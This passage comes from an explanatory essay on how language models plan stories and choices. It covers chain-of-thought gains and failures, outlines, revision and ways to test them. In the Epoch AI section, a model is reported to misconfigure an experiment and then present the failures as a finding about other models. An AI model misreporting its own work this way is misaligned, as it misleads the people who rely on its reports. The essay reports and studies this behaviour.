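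Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, a plan the model forms when it reads the prompt could change as it writes the first pages of a story. The change might bring the story closer to the request, but a conventional opening could also shift the plan towards a conventional ending.

### From a rhyme to a plot

Planning a couplet is unusually easy because the model knows roughly where the rhyme will fall, and any of a few words will complete it. A plot requires several interdependent decisions spread over thousands of tokens, and often no single word represents the outcome. Planning also seems to involve separate skills for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that a model could plan ahead when choosing "an" without planning a line of verse, and Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B used different attention heads for rhymes and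 for answers to questions. A model's ability to plan rhymes is therefore weak evidence that it can plan a plot.

Researchers could first test for planning in a long story without looking inside the network. A model would write the first chapter of a mystery, with no outline or written reasoning, and then finish the story a hundred times from that point. Every run would start from the same internal state because the text is the same. If the gardener is guilty in 50 of the stories and the sister in the other 50, the culprit was not yet fixed at the end of the chapter, even if a probe could decode one from the internal state. Repeating the test from later chapters would show when the outcome becomes fixed.

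If the gardener is guilty in nearly all of them, the model may have planned it, but he may also be the default culprit, or the chapter may already point to him. To find out, researchers would need to change the model's internal state without changing the text. They could subtract its internal state after openings that led to the gardener from its state after openings that led to the sister, then add the difference at the end of chapter one. If the model plans forward, the sister should be guilty more often than after a random change of the same size. If it also plans backward, the middle chapters should contain more clues against her, which readers could judge without seeing the ending.

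The internal change might only make the model mention the sister in its next sentence, and the rest of the story could follow from that mention. To rule this out, researchers could make the same change but have the model read the original middle chapters before it writes the ending. If the sister is still guilty more often, the network has kept the plan internally through those chapters. If the effect disappears, it depended on what the model had written.

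## When written reasoning improves a choice and when it does not

If a model writes "Vera can't have caffeine" just before the waiter arrives, it states a fact that is only implied on page one. The fact is now close to the decision, in words that attention can easily match to a drink, and this changes the probabilities of tea, coffee and water.

All of this depends on the model writing that sentence. It might instead write that Vera has walked through the rain, looks upset and would want something warm. That is sensible reasoning about a character, but it leaves out caffeine and makes water less likely than if the model had written nothing.

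### What the reasoning has to contain

A model samples its reasoning just as it samples a story, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning on different runs. If *x* is the story so far, *r* is the reasoning and *y* is the drink, then

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

with the sum running over everything the model might write as reasoning. The chance of water is an average over reasoning that mentions caffeine and reasoning that doesn't.

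Suppose the reasoning mentions the caffeine rule with probability *m*. If it does, water gets a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier example. If it settles on a warm drink instead, water gets 0.02. The overall chance of water is

0.9*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*) = 0.02 + 0.88*m*

A model that misses the link and answers immediately gives water 0.10. Written reasoning improves on that if the model mentions caffeine in it more than about 9% of the time. A model that partly makes the link without writing it down, like the one that gave water 0.42, gains only if it mentions caffeine in its reasoning more than 45% of the time. Written reasoning therefore helps most when the model is likely to write down the deciding fact and unlikely to use it otherwise.

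### Where the gains are largest

Researchers first studied written reasoning by prompting ordinary models to think step by step (chain-of-thought). *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) compiled 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and immediate answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it.

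The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

To find out why, the researchers separated planning from execution. For a mathematics problem, the model wrote a short program as its plan. It then either gave the answer immediately or worked through the program in writing, or the researchers ran the program on a computer. On many datasets, working through the program in writing helped much more than having the program alone, and running it on a computer was usually better still. Chain-of-thought mainly helped models carry out a series of operations and keep track of the results, which is also where the theorems on serial computation predict a benefit.

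Choosing Vera's drink involves very little work of that kind. Some of the other tests are closer to that choice, and their results are mixed. Written reasoning helped little or not at all on commonsense questions and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each take several steps of reasoning. But models did moderately better on murder mysteries, which required them to piece together motive, means and opportunity from a story. Across the datasets that test knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Of those, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, where mathematics accounted for most of the improvement. Writing can evidently help a model combine facts from a story, but in 2024 it helped much less reliably with that than with calculations.

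### What changed with reasoning models

Written reasoning still helps mostly with the same kinds of task, even in reasoning models, which practise writing long chains-of-thought during reinforcement learning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark, in which extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games. The benchmark also covers 72 domains where reasoning brings little or no benefit. It often doesn't improve answers to simple factual questions, and unnecessary reasoning can make them worse.

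However, the kind of task has become a less reliable guide to whether written reasoning helps, because models can now do some symbolic tasks without it. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the individual characters of a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking switched off and 0.819 with it switched on. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on the four tasks the model had nearly mastered. The paper's explanation is that reasoning makes the output format more variable, which does more harm than good on tasks a model already performs well.

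The benefit of written reasoning is also harder to measure when a model reasons without being asked, because its "immediate" answers then involve reasoning too. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that this unprompted reasoning changes how models rank by measured gain.

In fiction, a fitting choice often depends on what a character knows or believes. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind, and tests of it give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series. The reasoning models did clearly better on the ToMBench benchmark, but they did worse in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on HiToM. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to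 reasoning.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a common answer that happens to be right. In one task from *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which uses data from school exercises, models had to predict the wrong answer that students chose most often. The ordinary version of Qwen3-80B was right 47.9% of the time and the thinking version 40.2%. The thinking version was 3.4 points more accurate on another task, judging how well questions distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. Predicting the most common mistake requires a guess about students as a group, and analyzing how a student ought to think may be a poor substitute for knowing what students usually do.

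Reasoning also does not help if it does not include a check of the cue that misleads the model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that, when judging sources of information, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B all responded to sources with specious numbers much as they did to sources with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off. In three of the four models, thinking made the way a source presented its claims slightly or moderately more influential.

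### When longer reasoning makes an answer worse

A longer chain-of-thought might include a deciding fact that a short one missed, but it might also include more reasons for the wrong answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In the simplest, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant statements, for example about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits the person has.

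Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. Its reasoning tended to start with the irrelevant details, move to the simple answer and then return to the details. With five irrelevant statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest.

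The R1 figures come from ranking five responses to the same question by length, so confusion may have caused the long responses rather than the reverse. R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers varied how much reasoning they asked for. The evidence from Opus 4 is stronger because its accuracy fell under both methods.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Here too the obvious answer was a good one, since study time was the best predictor and had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Without examples to learn from, Opus 4 relied less on study time as it reasoned for longer, and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were less informative. Giving the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

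A strong cue in a question can also misdirect the reasoning. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that sound like famous puzzles but have trivial answers. One uses the wording of the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks how many rooms there are. Models tried to solve the paradox instead. Adding irrelevant statements made OpenAI's o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

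Gema and colleagues chose these unusual tasks to expose the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high no matter how long the models reasoned. Even on the counting task, o3 did better with more reasoning when the distractions were code.

### Going back over the same ideas

A longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily contain more ideas. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 of R1's chains. The model usually restates the problem, works through it to a first answer and then reconsiders that answer several times. In some rounds it tries a new approach, but in many it returns to an approach it has already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

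In one problem, R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. It treated the three as a block and got the correct answer, 720. In the next round, it fixed one person's seat instead and got 240. It was still comparing the two answers in round 13, and in round 20 it got 480.

R1's reasoning chains were more repetitive on harder mathematics problems, with more reused five-word sequences and a less varied vocabulary. Marjanović and colleagues also found that R1 was most accurate within a certain range of chain lengths for each problem, and substantially less accurate beyond it. In Vera's case, a model could repeatedly check whether tea suits a rainy afternoon without going back to page one. Longer reasoning makes the model more likely to mention caffeine only if it considers something new in the later rounds.

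### How a bad step spreads

An early mistake in written reasoning can also affect everything that follows. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to infer the rules of altered games from records of play. In their version of poker, for example, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. But on one altered chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

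The researchers describe how errors accumulate with a simple model. Let *e*ₖ be the difference between the model's belief and the truth after step *k*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each new step, and α, between −1 and 1, measures how relevant the step is to the problem. If ε is the random error in carrying out the step, then

*e*ₖ = (1 − γα) *e*ₖ₋₁ + γε

With γ at 0.5 and no random error, a perfectly relevant step halves the difference. A slightly misleading step, with α at −0.2, increases it by 10%, and ten of them in a row multiply it by 2.6.

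Jin and colleagues also derive an optimal number of steps, beyond which the expected error rises. The equation has such an optimum only if later steps differ from earlier ones. If all steps are equally good on average, the expected squared error either moves steadily towards a fixed level or grows from the start. Distraction and rumination could plausibly make later steps worse.

In most of the games, more than 80% of the failures came from mistakes within a step, rather than from asking the wrong question or stopping at the wrong time. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits. Models that learn to reason mostly from mathematics might well apply its methods to other problems, although the study did not test this.

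The comparison between models is weak evidence that reasoning itself does harm. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, while the version of R1 in this experiment had 32 billion. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested and judged whether each rule was correct. Attempts to improve the reasoning are more informative because they compare each model with itself. The models received a template for finding the relevant pieces, proposing rules and checking them, along with worked examples that avoided arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on several hidden rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models then did better than the non-reasoning ones, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than its presence.

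### Looking ahead without using the result

Reasoning can contain useful information that doesn't affect the choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. For 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to extract every move and anticipated reply in the reasoning, producing 9,696 search trees.

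On average, a model's deepest line of play went between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting the moves of both players. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from the moves they played rather than from written reasoning.

The researchers then tried to predict each move from the search tree using two formulas. One worked backwards from the deepest positions, as a careful player would. The other, "myopic" formula scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic formula predicted moves better for every model they could fit. It was right and the deeper formula wrong on 1,236 turns, and the reverse was true on 512.

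For three of the models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. Deleting the longest analysis of a rejected move changed it on at most 1.2%. When they restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate effect, the choice differed from the original on 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced this by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

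The written reasoning clearly influenced the move, but the lookahead in it contributed almost nothing. This test might miss some lookahead, because a paragraph about a move's immediate effect may include a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The formulas might miss it too. Chen and colleagues also point out that ignoring distant positions could be sensible if the model predicts them badly, and that they tested only one game.

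GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. Across models, success depended on how many different first moves a model considered. Once the researchers controlled for this number, looking further ahead made no significant difference. For models that considered only a few moves, choosing which ones to consider mattered most.

The same may be true of other choices. A model that writes at length about how Vera would enjoy her tea, and how the conversation would go from there, has considered only one drink. If it wrote a shorter list of drinks that included water, it could use the caffeine rule to choose between them.

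### Fit in stories and advice

A program can check answers to games and mathematics problems, but it usually can't check stories or advice. Sprague and colleagues ran one of their tests on BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks with free-form answers. Models planned each response before writing it, and GPT-4o mini scored only the final response from 1 to 5. Planning only slightly increased the share of responses that scored at least 4, even though many of the tasks involved mathematics or other reasoning that chain-of-thought improves in other tests.

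The researchers suggest that planning a long answer in advance may not be enough to bring out a model's reasoning ability. A general score could also miss an improvement in how well a detail fits the scene. A well-written café scene might earn a 4 whether Vera drinks tea or water, especially if the judge overlooks her tablets too.

None of these studies used human readers to judge whether thinking made the choices in a story or a piece of advice fit better. Researchers could test this with pairs of stories, one with the deciding fact and one without, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The same model would continue each story with thinking on and off. Readers would judge whether each choice fits, and the researchers could count how often the reasoning mentions the fact. A low count would suggest that the model isn't searching for the fact, while a high count with poor choices would suggest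 that it identifies the fact but doesn't use it when choosing.

### Variety in stories and ideas

Thinking seems to have little effect on how similar a model's stories are. D K and Hatzel repeated their comparison of narratives for Qwen3 30B with thinking on and off, using a small model as the judge. When one of the two candidate stories came from the same version of Qwen3 as the reference story, the judge chose it 89.8% of the time with thinking and 83.5% without. For OLMo 3.1, the figures for the thinking model and its ordinary counterpart were 93.5% and 89.8%, and they describe the thinking model's figure as the lower one.

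The paper concludes that the effect is mild at most and depends on the model family. The judge agreed with human judgements only 77% of the time, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, the result fits the view that preference training causes the sameness, since a model can choose the usual plot in its reasoning, before it begins the story.

Written steps can increase variety when the instructions ask for it. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked GPT-4o and human participants to propose ten fitness products each. In the chain-of-thought condition, they first wrote short titles, then changed the titles to make them more different from each other before expanding them into full ideas.

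The researchers distinguish two sources of sameness. Separate sessions draw on the same pooled knowledge, so they tend to start with similar ideas. Within a session, early ideas influence later ones, which psychologists call fixation. Giving each session the persona of an ordinary person, such as a "Zumba-loving college student", made the sessions differ more but increased fixation. Chain-of-thought reduced fixation, and combining it with personas produced more varied ideas than people did. The team repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

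Deng and colleagues compared ideas by meaning instead of using the usual similarity scores. Those scores rated two people's suggestions to eat more fruit at only 0.37, but a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope at 0.71. Their chain-of-thought prompt also explicitly told the model to make the ideas different, so the gain is not evidence that reasoning adds variety by itself. The gain may come mostly from that instruction, or from leaving the details until the titles are settled.

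Another way to add variety is to change the language a model thinks in. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, began the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 14 other languages, then had the model answer in English. They collected 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and used a classifier to count how many were meaningfully different. The table shows the share of distinct answers and GPT-4o mini's quality scores out of 100.

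| Model | Distinct, thinking in English | Distinct, other languages | Quality, thinking in English | Quality, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 38.3% | 46.0% | 95.8 | 93.6 |

The gain was roughly one more distinct answer in every 15, and quality dropped by one or two points. Gains were larger for languages that the model represents less like English, and using a different language for each of the 15 answers increased variety further.

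A likely explanation is that reasoning in Danish or Hebrew gives the model a different context to continue from, which leads to a somewhat different set of likely answers. But the language contains no information about Vera, so changing it, like raising the temperature, can add variety without fitting the drink to her.

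## What outlines and revision add

Everything that should decide Vera's drink is on the page before she orders, but other choices depend on text that hasn't been written yet. In a detective story, an early chapter has to contain the clue that will later convict the sister, so the writer has to know by then that she did it. If a model writes from left to right without a plan, its best guess for that chapter is whatever such chapters usually contain.

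An outline lets the model decide how a story ends before it writes the beginning. In a mystery, the model first writes a short plan that names the culprit, then has that plan in its input when it writes chapter one. With revision, the model writes a whole draft, processes it again from the first layer up, and changes chapter one to suit the ending. Both methods give the model a written decision about the ending that it can use when working on the beginning.

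### Planning a plot in stages

*STORYTELLER* (2025) presents a planning system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model uses the user's request to write a premise, which sets the period and place, and a synopsis with the main plot and its twists. It then writes a title and summary for every chapter.

Next, the model plans each chapter's events as subject-verb-object triplets, such as "Tom gives key". It starts by choosing first and last events that connect the chapter to the neighbouring chapters. Then it proposes the events in between, one at a time, until they lead to the last one.

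A program records the events in a timeline and in a graph that links the characters, places and objects. For each proposed event, it looks up recent events with the same subject or object, and the model checks the proposal against them. The model either accepts the event or changes it and gives a reason. It writes the prose last, following the planned events and using text from the previous chapter as a guide to style.

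The lookup puts old facts next to the choice they affect, as a written reminder about caffeine would for Vera. But it finds only events directly linked to the proposal. For "Vera orders tea", the program would return events that involve Vera or tea, such as "Vera takes tablets". It would miss the rule that the tablets must not be taken with caffeine, because that rule mentions neither Vera nor tea.

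The researchers tested the system on 200 story prompts from Reddit. GPT-4o compared each story with one it had written from a plain request, on a scale where the plain story always scores 50.

| System | Average words | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 1,076 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DOC v2, an earlier outline system | 7,323 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Full planning system | 7,594 | 72.8 | 89.4 |
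| Without the graph | 7,459 | 67.8 | 87.7 |
| Without the review of events | 5,204 | 67.7 | 79.1 |

Native English speakers also compared pairs of stories. They preferred the full system's stories to plain GPT-4o's 91% of the time and to DOC v2's 82% of the time.

The 91% figure is weak evidence about the effect of outlines, because the planned stories were seven times as long and took many more calls to the model. The comparison with DOC v2 is closer, since both systems ran on GPT-4o and wrote stories of similar length. DOC v2 also starts from a detailed outline, yet its overall score was hardly better than that of a plain request. Length and an outline were therefore not enough for a high score from this judge, and the other system's way of planning seems to have made a difference. Its review of events may be part of the reason, although removing that step also made the stories 2,390 words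 shorter. None of the comparisons had plain GPT-4o write stories of the same length, with the same amount of computing, but without an outline.

### Whether the outline is a default too

An outline comes from the same model as the prose. Suppose a model writing without one makes the gardener guilty in 60% of its mysteries, the sister in 30% and the doctor in 10%. If it chooses culprits at the same rates when outlining, and then follows its outlines, the mix of endings won't change. The parts of each story will fit together better, though, because the early chapters can include clues that point to the right person. If preference training has made the model favor its most likely culprit even more, as it seems to do with other choices in stories, the gardener will be guilty in nearly every outline.

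The variety scores in *STORYTELLER* count different verbs and word sequences within a story, so they can't show whether stories differ from one another. A hundred stories about the same lighthouse keeper could all score well. *STORYTELLER* also examines how the model corrected its planned events in 50 stories, where the main problems were redundancy and faulty logic. Evidently, the model often proposed events that repeated earlier ones, even while planning.

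An outline is short, so variety is easier to add there than in a finished story. A writer could ask a model for twenty outlines and have a program pick one at random, as with the lists of jokes and names. Researchers could measure the sameness by collecting a hundred outlines for one mystery prompt and counting how often each culprit appears.

### Clues before the solution

Detective fiction is a hard test of planning because the story has to mislead its readers and still give them a fair chance of solving the case. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, make this requirement measurable by imagining several kinds of reader. A gullible reader takes everything at face value, a brilliant reader draws the best possible conclusion from the clues, and a know-it-all reader also knows how the writer tends to construct stories.

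They prove that no single reader can be misled and well informed at the same moment. The argument uses the expected log loss of a reader's guesses about the culprit. With *n* equally likely suspects and no clues, the loss is log *n*. Suppose that by some point in the story the clues have lowered the brilliant reader's loss by *C*, while false leads have raised another reader's loss by *D* above log *n*. The gap between the two readers is then

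(log *n* + *D*) − (log *n* − *C*) = *C* + *D*

With four suspects, log *n* is 1.39. If the brilliant reader's loss is 0.5 and the misled reader's is 2.0, *C* is 0.89, *D* is 0.61 and the gap, *C* + *D*, is 1.5. If one reader is both, the gap is zero, so *C* and *D* cannot both be positive. A real person can have both experiences only in turn, first following the false leads and then seeing what the clues meant once the solution is revealed. The writer therefore needs clues that read one way before the solution is revealed and another way after, and these are very hard to write without knowing the solution.

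Wagner and colleagues had 13 models from Google, Meta and OpenAI write ten 25-paragraph detective stories each. The instructions asked for a false suspect and a solution that made sense afterwards. The models wrote one paragraph at a time, and any reasoning they produced for one paragraph was unavailable for the next. If a model's reasoning for paragraph three made the sister guilty, that choice was lost by paragraph four unless the story hinted at it. The experiment tests how well models place clues without an outline.

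To simulate the gullible reader, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini guess the culprit after each paragraph and told it to ignore the possibility of false leads. Surprise is the share of paragraphs at which it guessed wrong. For the know-it-all reader, they had the writing model continue its own story 5 to 20 times from set points and counted who turned out to be guilty. This is close to the test for planning in a mystery proposed earlier. If *A* is the share of paragraphs at which a reader's best guess is right, the fair play score is

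*A*(know-it-all) − *A*(gullible)

The researchers require a score of at least 1/25, an advantage of one paragraph. Six of the ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B and four of the ten by GPT-4o fell short. Average surprise ranged from 0.35 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but larger and newer models were not consistently better at fair play. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before each paragraph helped modestly, even though the model did not retain that reasoning.

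Twenty people also read 54 of these stories and 11 by Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle, guessing the culprit after every paragraph. With these readers in place of the know-it-all, the average fair play score was 0.325 for Christie, 0.127 for the models and 0.067 for Conan Doyle. Conan Doyle's low score doesn't mean his mysteries are bad, because many Sherlock Holmes stories are more about how the crime happened than who did it. The readers rated the two authors' stories much higher than the models' for fairness, coherence and enjoyment. Ratings for surprise were similar, perhaps because a surprising culprit is easy to produce if the clues don't have to point to anyone.

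A default choice can make a mystery look coherent on this measure. If a model always makes the gardener guilty, its continuations will agree on the culprit from the first paragraph, even if the story contains no clues. Wagner and colleagues generally did not find models settling on one culprit in this way. Still, a simulated reader who knew how the stories were made could name the culprit almost every time, even without having read any of the others. Every story had to include one false suspect, so identifying that character may be enough to reveal the culprit.

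The obvious next experiment is to give the same models an outline with the culprit, the false suspect and the clues, and keep it in their input throughout. The know-it-all measure would then have to change, because continuations written with the outline in the input would nearly always identify the planned culprit, however poor the clues were. Researchers would have to sample the continuations without the outline or rely on human readers.

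### Training on how writers think

Another approach is to teach a model how writers plan. *COIG-Writer* (Li, Ying, Qu and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, from poetry to advertising. University students worked backwards from each text, writing a request that might have prompted it and the reasoning that might have led from the request to the text. The reasoning covers matters such as structure, plot development and revision. Because the students reconstructed it, it may differ from what the original writers thought.

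The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on this material, mixed with different amounts of general training data in Chinese and English. Four graduate-level judges, who didn't know which model had written each text, compared the results with those of a model trained only on the 20,000 general examples. The table shows how often they preferred the model trained on the creative material.

| General examples added to the creative ones | Preferred in Chinese | Preferred in English |
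|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 20,000 | 62.7% | 46.5% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both models had the same general training. The extra material clearly helped in Chinese, where the two models' texts were also about equally long. The judges described the general model's Chinese writing as fluent but said its paragraphs did not connect logically, which is a problem of fit. In English, the material neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt, because with 353 prompts, 46.5% is close enough to 50% to be chance. The model trained on the creative examples alone replied in Chinese to 12% of the English prompts.

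If the students' reasoning had taught a general planning skill, some of that skill should have carried over to English. *COIG-Writer* attributes the difference between the languages to culture and to the amount of good creative writing already available in English. A more basic problem is that no model was trained on the same 1,665 texts without the reasoning, so the gain in Chinese could come from the reasoning or from more good Chinese prose.

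Reinforcement learning can train a model to plan without anyone reconstructing a writer's thoughts. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book. They rewarded each plan by how much it improved predictions of the author's actual chapter. In paired comparisons, people preferred the chapters written from these plans on almost every measure.

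A reward of this kind can work against default choices. Suppose the reward equals the fall in log loss. In the café example, a plan that always specifies tea might raise tea from 60% to 90% and lower coffee to 7% and water to 3%. This plan gains whenever the character orders tea, but it loses 0.31 on average over all café stories because the pooled probabilities were already the best guess. A plan that includes the caffeine rule gains 1.76 on average for characters like Vera. To earn a reward on average, a plan has to include something from the earlier chapters that the model would otherwise miss.

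### Revision on a model's own judgement

Revision can repair a choice that no plan covered. In the story of the spare key, a first draft might end with Paul opening Vera's door although nobody ever gave him the key. A model that can write only the current page can only explain this awkwardly. If it finds the gap on a second pass, it can add a scene on page 14 in which Ines hands him the key.

Early studies differed on whether models can do this alone. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had a model write a draft, comment on it and revise it using those comments. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains in mathematics were very small because the model mostly failed to spot its errors.

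*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models' accuracy on reasoning problems tended to fall when they reviewed their answers without outside help. Some earlier studies had found gains because they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues also repeated a task from *Self-Refine* in which the model had to write text using a given list of words. The original request had not clearly asked for every word to be included, but the feedback step had. With a clearer request, the model's first drafts were better than the revised drafts produced under the original one.

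A little arithmetic explains why both results are possible. Let *p* be the share of choices that are good in the first draft, *c* the chance that revision corrects a bad one, and *b* the chance that it spoils a good one. The share of good choices after revision is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

If revision corrects 30% of the bad choices and spoils 5% of the good ones, a draft with 50% good choices improves to 62.5%, but a draft with 90% good choices drops to 88.5%. A better first draft has fewer mistakes to correct and more good choices to spoil, so a stronger model has to be much more selective about what it changes.

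Recent models still tend to revise for too long. IBM describes an experiment in which models drew famous paintings and repeatedly reviewed their own work. In all eight scored runs, the final drawing had a lower rating than an earlier version. This is weak evidence, because if the ratings varied at random, the last of 22 versions would be the best in only about one run in 22. The individual runs are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, but the picture was best around the fifth attempt and then got worse. Claude Fable 5 checked its version 27 times, with almost no improvement after the fifth.

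Noticing a fault doesn't ensure that a model will fix it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two long runs in which agents carried out research projects and reviewed their own results. In these reviews, the agents identified many of the problems that human experts later raised, but they responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing with unpromising lines of work. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and made no fundamental change to their approach after that. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a shortage of computing was not the obstacle.

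### First attempts at real work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement.

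GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. That was a plausible interpretation of a high failure rate, but a second look at the experiment's set-up should have caught the token limit as the cause.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

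A model may struggle to revise unaided if it rates its own output above better work by a person. It would have little basis for changing a draft, and it might reject improvements that others offer. This risk is probably greater in fiction than in research or design, because fiction has less definite standards for checking the model's ratings.

Starting again doesn't help much if the new attempt resembles the old one. Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether they would explore different strategies. By a rough classification, players can build 32 types of deck, but each model used its most common type in 50% to 100% of its exploratory games. Newer models showed no clear tendency to try more types.

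### Checks from outside

An outside check, such as a test for a computer program, gives the model information that rereading its own work does not. If the test is reliable and the model changes only what fails, revision no longer spoils good choices. In the formula above, *b* becomes zero, so the share of good choices after revision is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which can't be lower than *p*.

Stories have no such test, but parts of them can be checked. A program could list every sentence in a draft that mentions Vera, and the model could compare each of her actions with the list. This works only if the list also includes the rule about the tablets, which might not mention her by name. For a mystery, readers who have not seen the outline could name their suspect after each chapter. The draft needs more clues if their guesses are no better than chance just before the solution, and a better false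 lead if everybody has the answer by chapter two. Wagner and colleagues suggest using their simulated readers for this, which would cost far less than recruiting people.

A second model is only partly an outside check. It may not share any bias the first one has towards its own draft, but if it learned from similar text, it may overlook the same facts. If both models default to tea in a café, they will agree about what Vera drinks. Human readers can miss her tablets too, so a useful reader needs a specific question, such as whether anything on page one rules out what she drinks on page thirty.

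Models can also fail to use good outside information. In Epoch AI's card game, they struggled even with an explicit strategy guide. A reader's report on chapter one will improve the story only if the model can work out which later scenes a change to that chapter affects.

### Equal budgets and blind judges

Outlines and revision both use extra computing, and a fair test has to give the alternatives the same amount. One alternative is simply to write several drafts and keep the best. If a model gives Vera water in 10% of its drafts, the chance that at least one of five independent drafts does so is

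1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

A method that uses as many tokens as five drafts should produce a better story than the best of five drafts chosen by a careful reader. The token count should include outlines, comments and discarded versions. The finished stories should also be about the same length, because judges may simply prefer longer ones.

The judges should be people who do not know which method produced each story. Models are poor substitutes if they favour their own output, and even when a model wrote both stories, its ratings can differ from people's. GPT-4o chose the planned stories in *STORYTELLER* over its own plain ones 63% of the time, with about 20% ties, while human judges chose them 91% of the time.

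A general preference for one method's stories would still not show whether its choices fit each story. To test that, researchers could write pairs of prompts that differ only in one fact about the ending. In one, Paul opens Vera's door with her spare key, and in the other, a locksmith opens it. Researchers would use each method to generate the story leading up to each ending, and judges would look for an earlier scene in which Paul gets the key. With a good method, the first story should include that scene and the second should not need it.

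## Whether the written reasoning is where the choice is made

Before continuing Vera's story, a model might write that she has come in from the rain and wants something warm, and then have her order tea. That reasoning may have led to the tea. Or the model may have already chosen tea because the scene is set in a café, and then written reasons to fit. The text could be identical in both cases.

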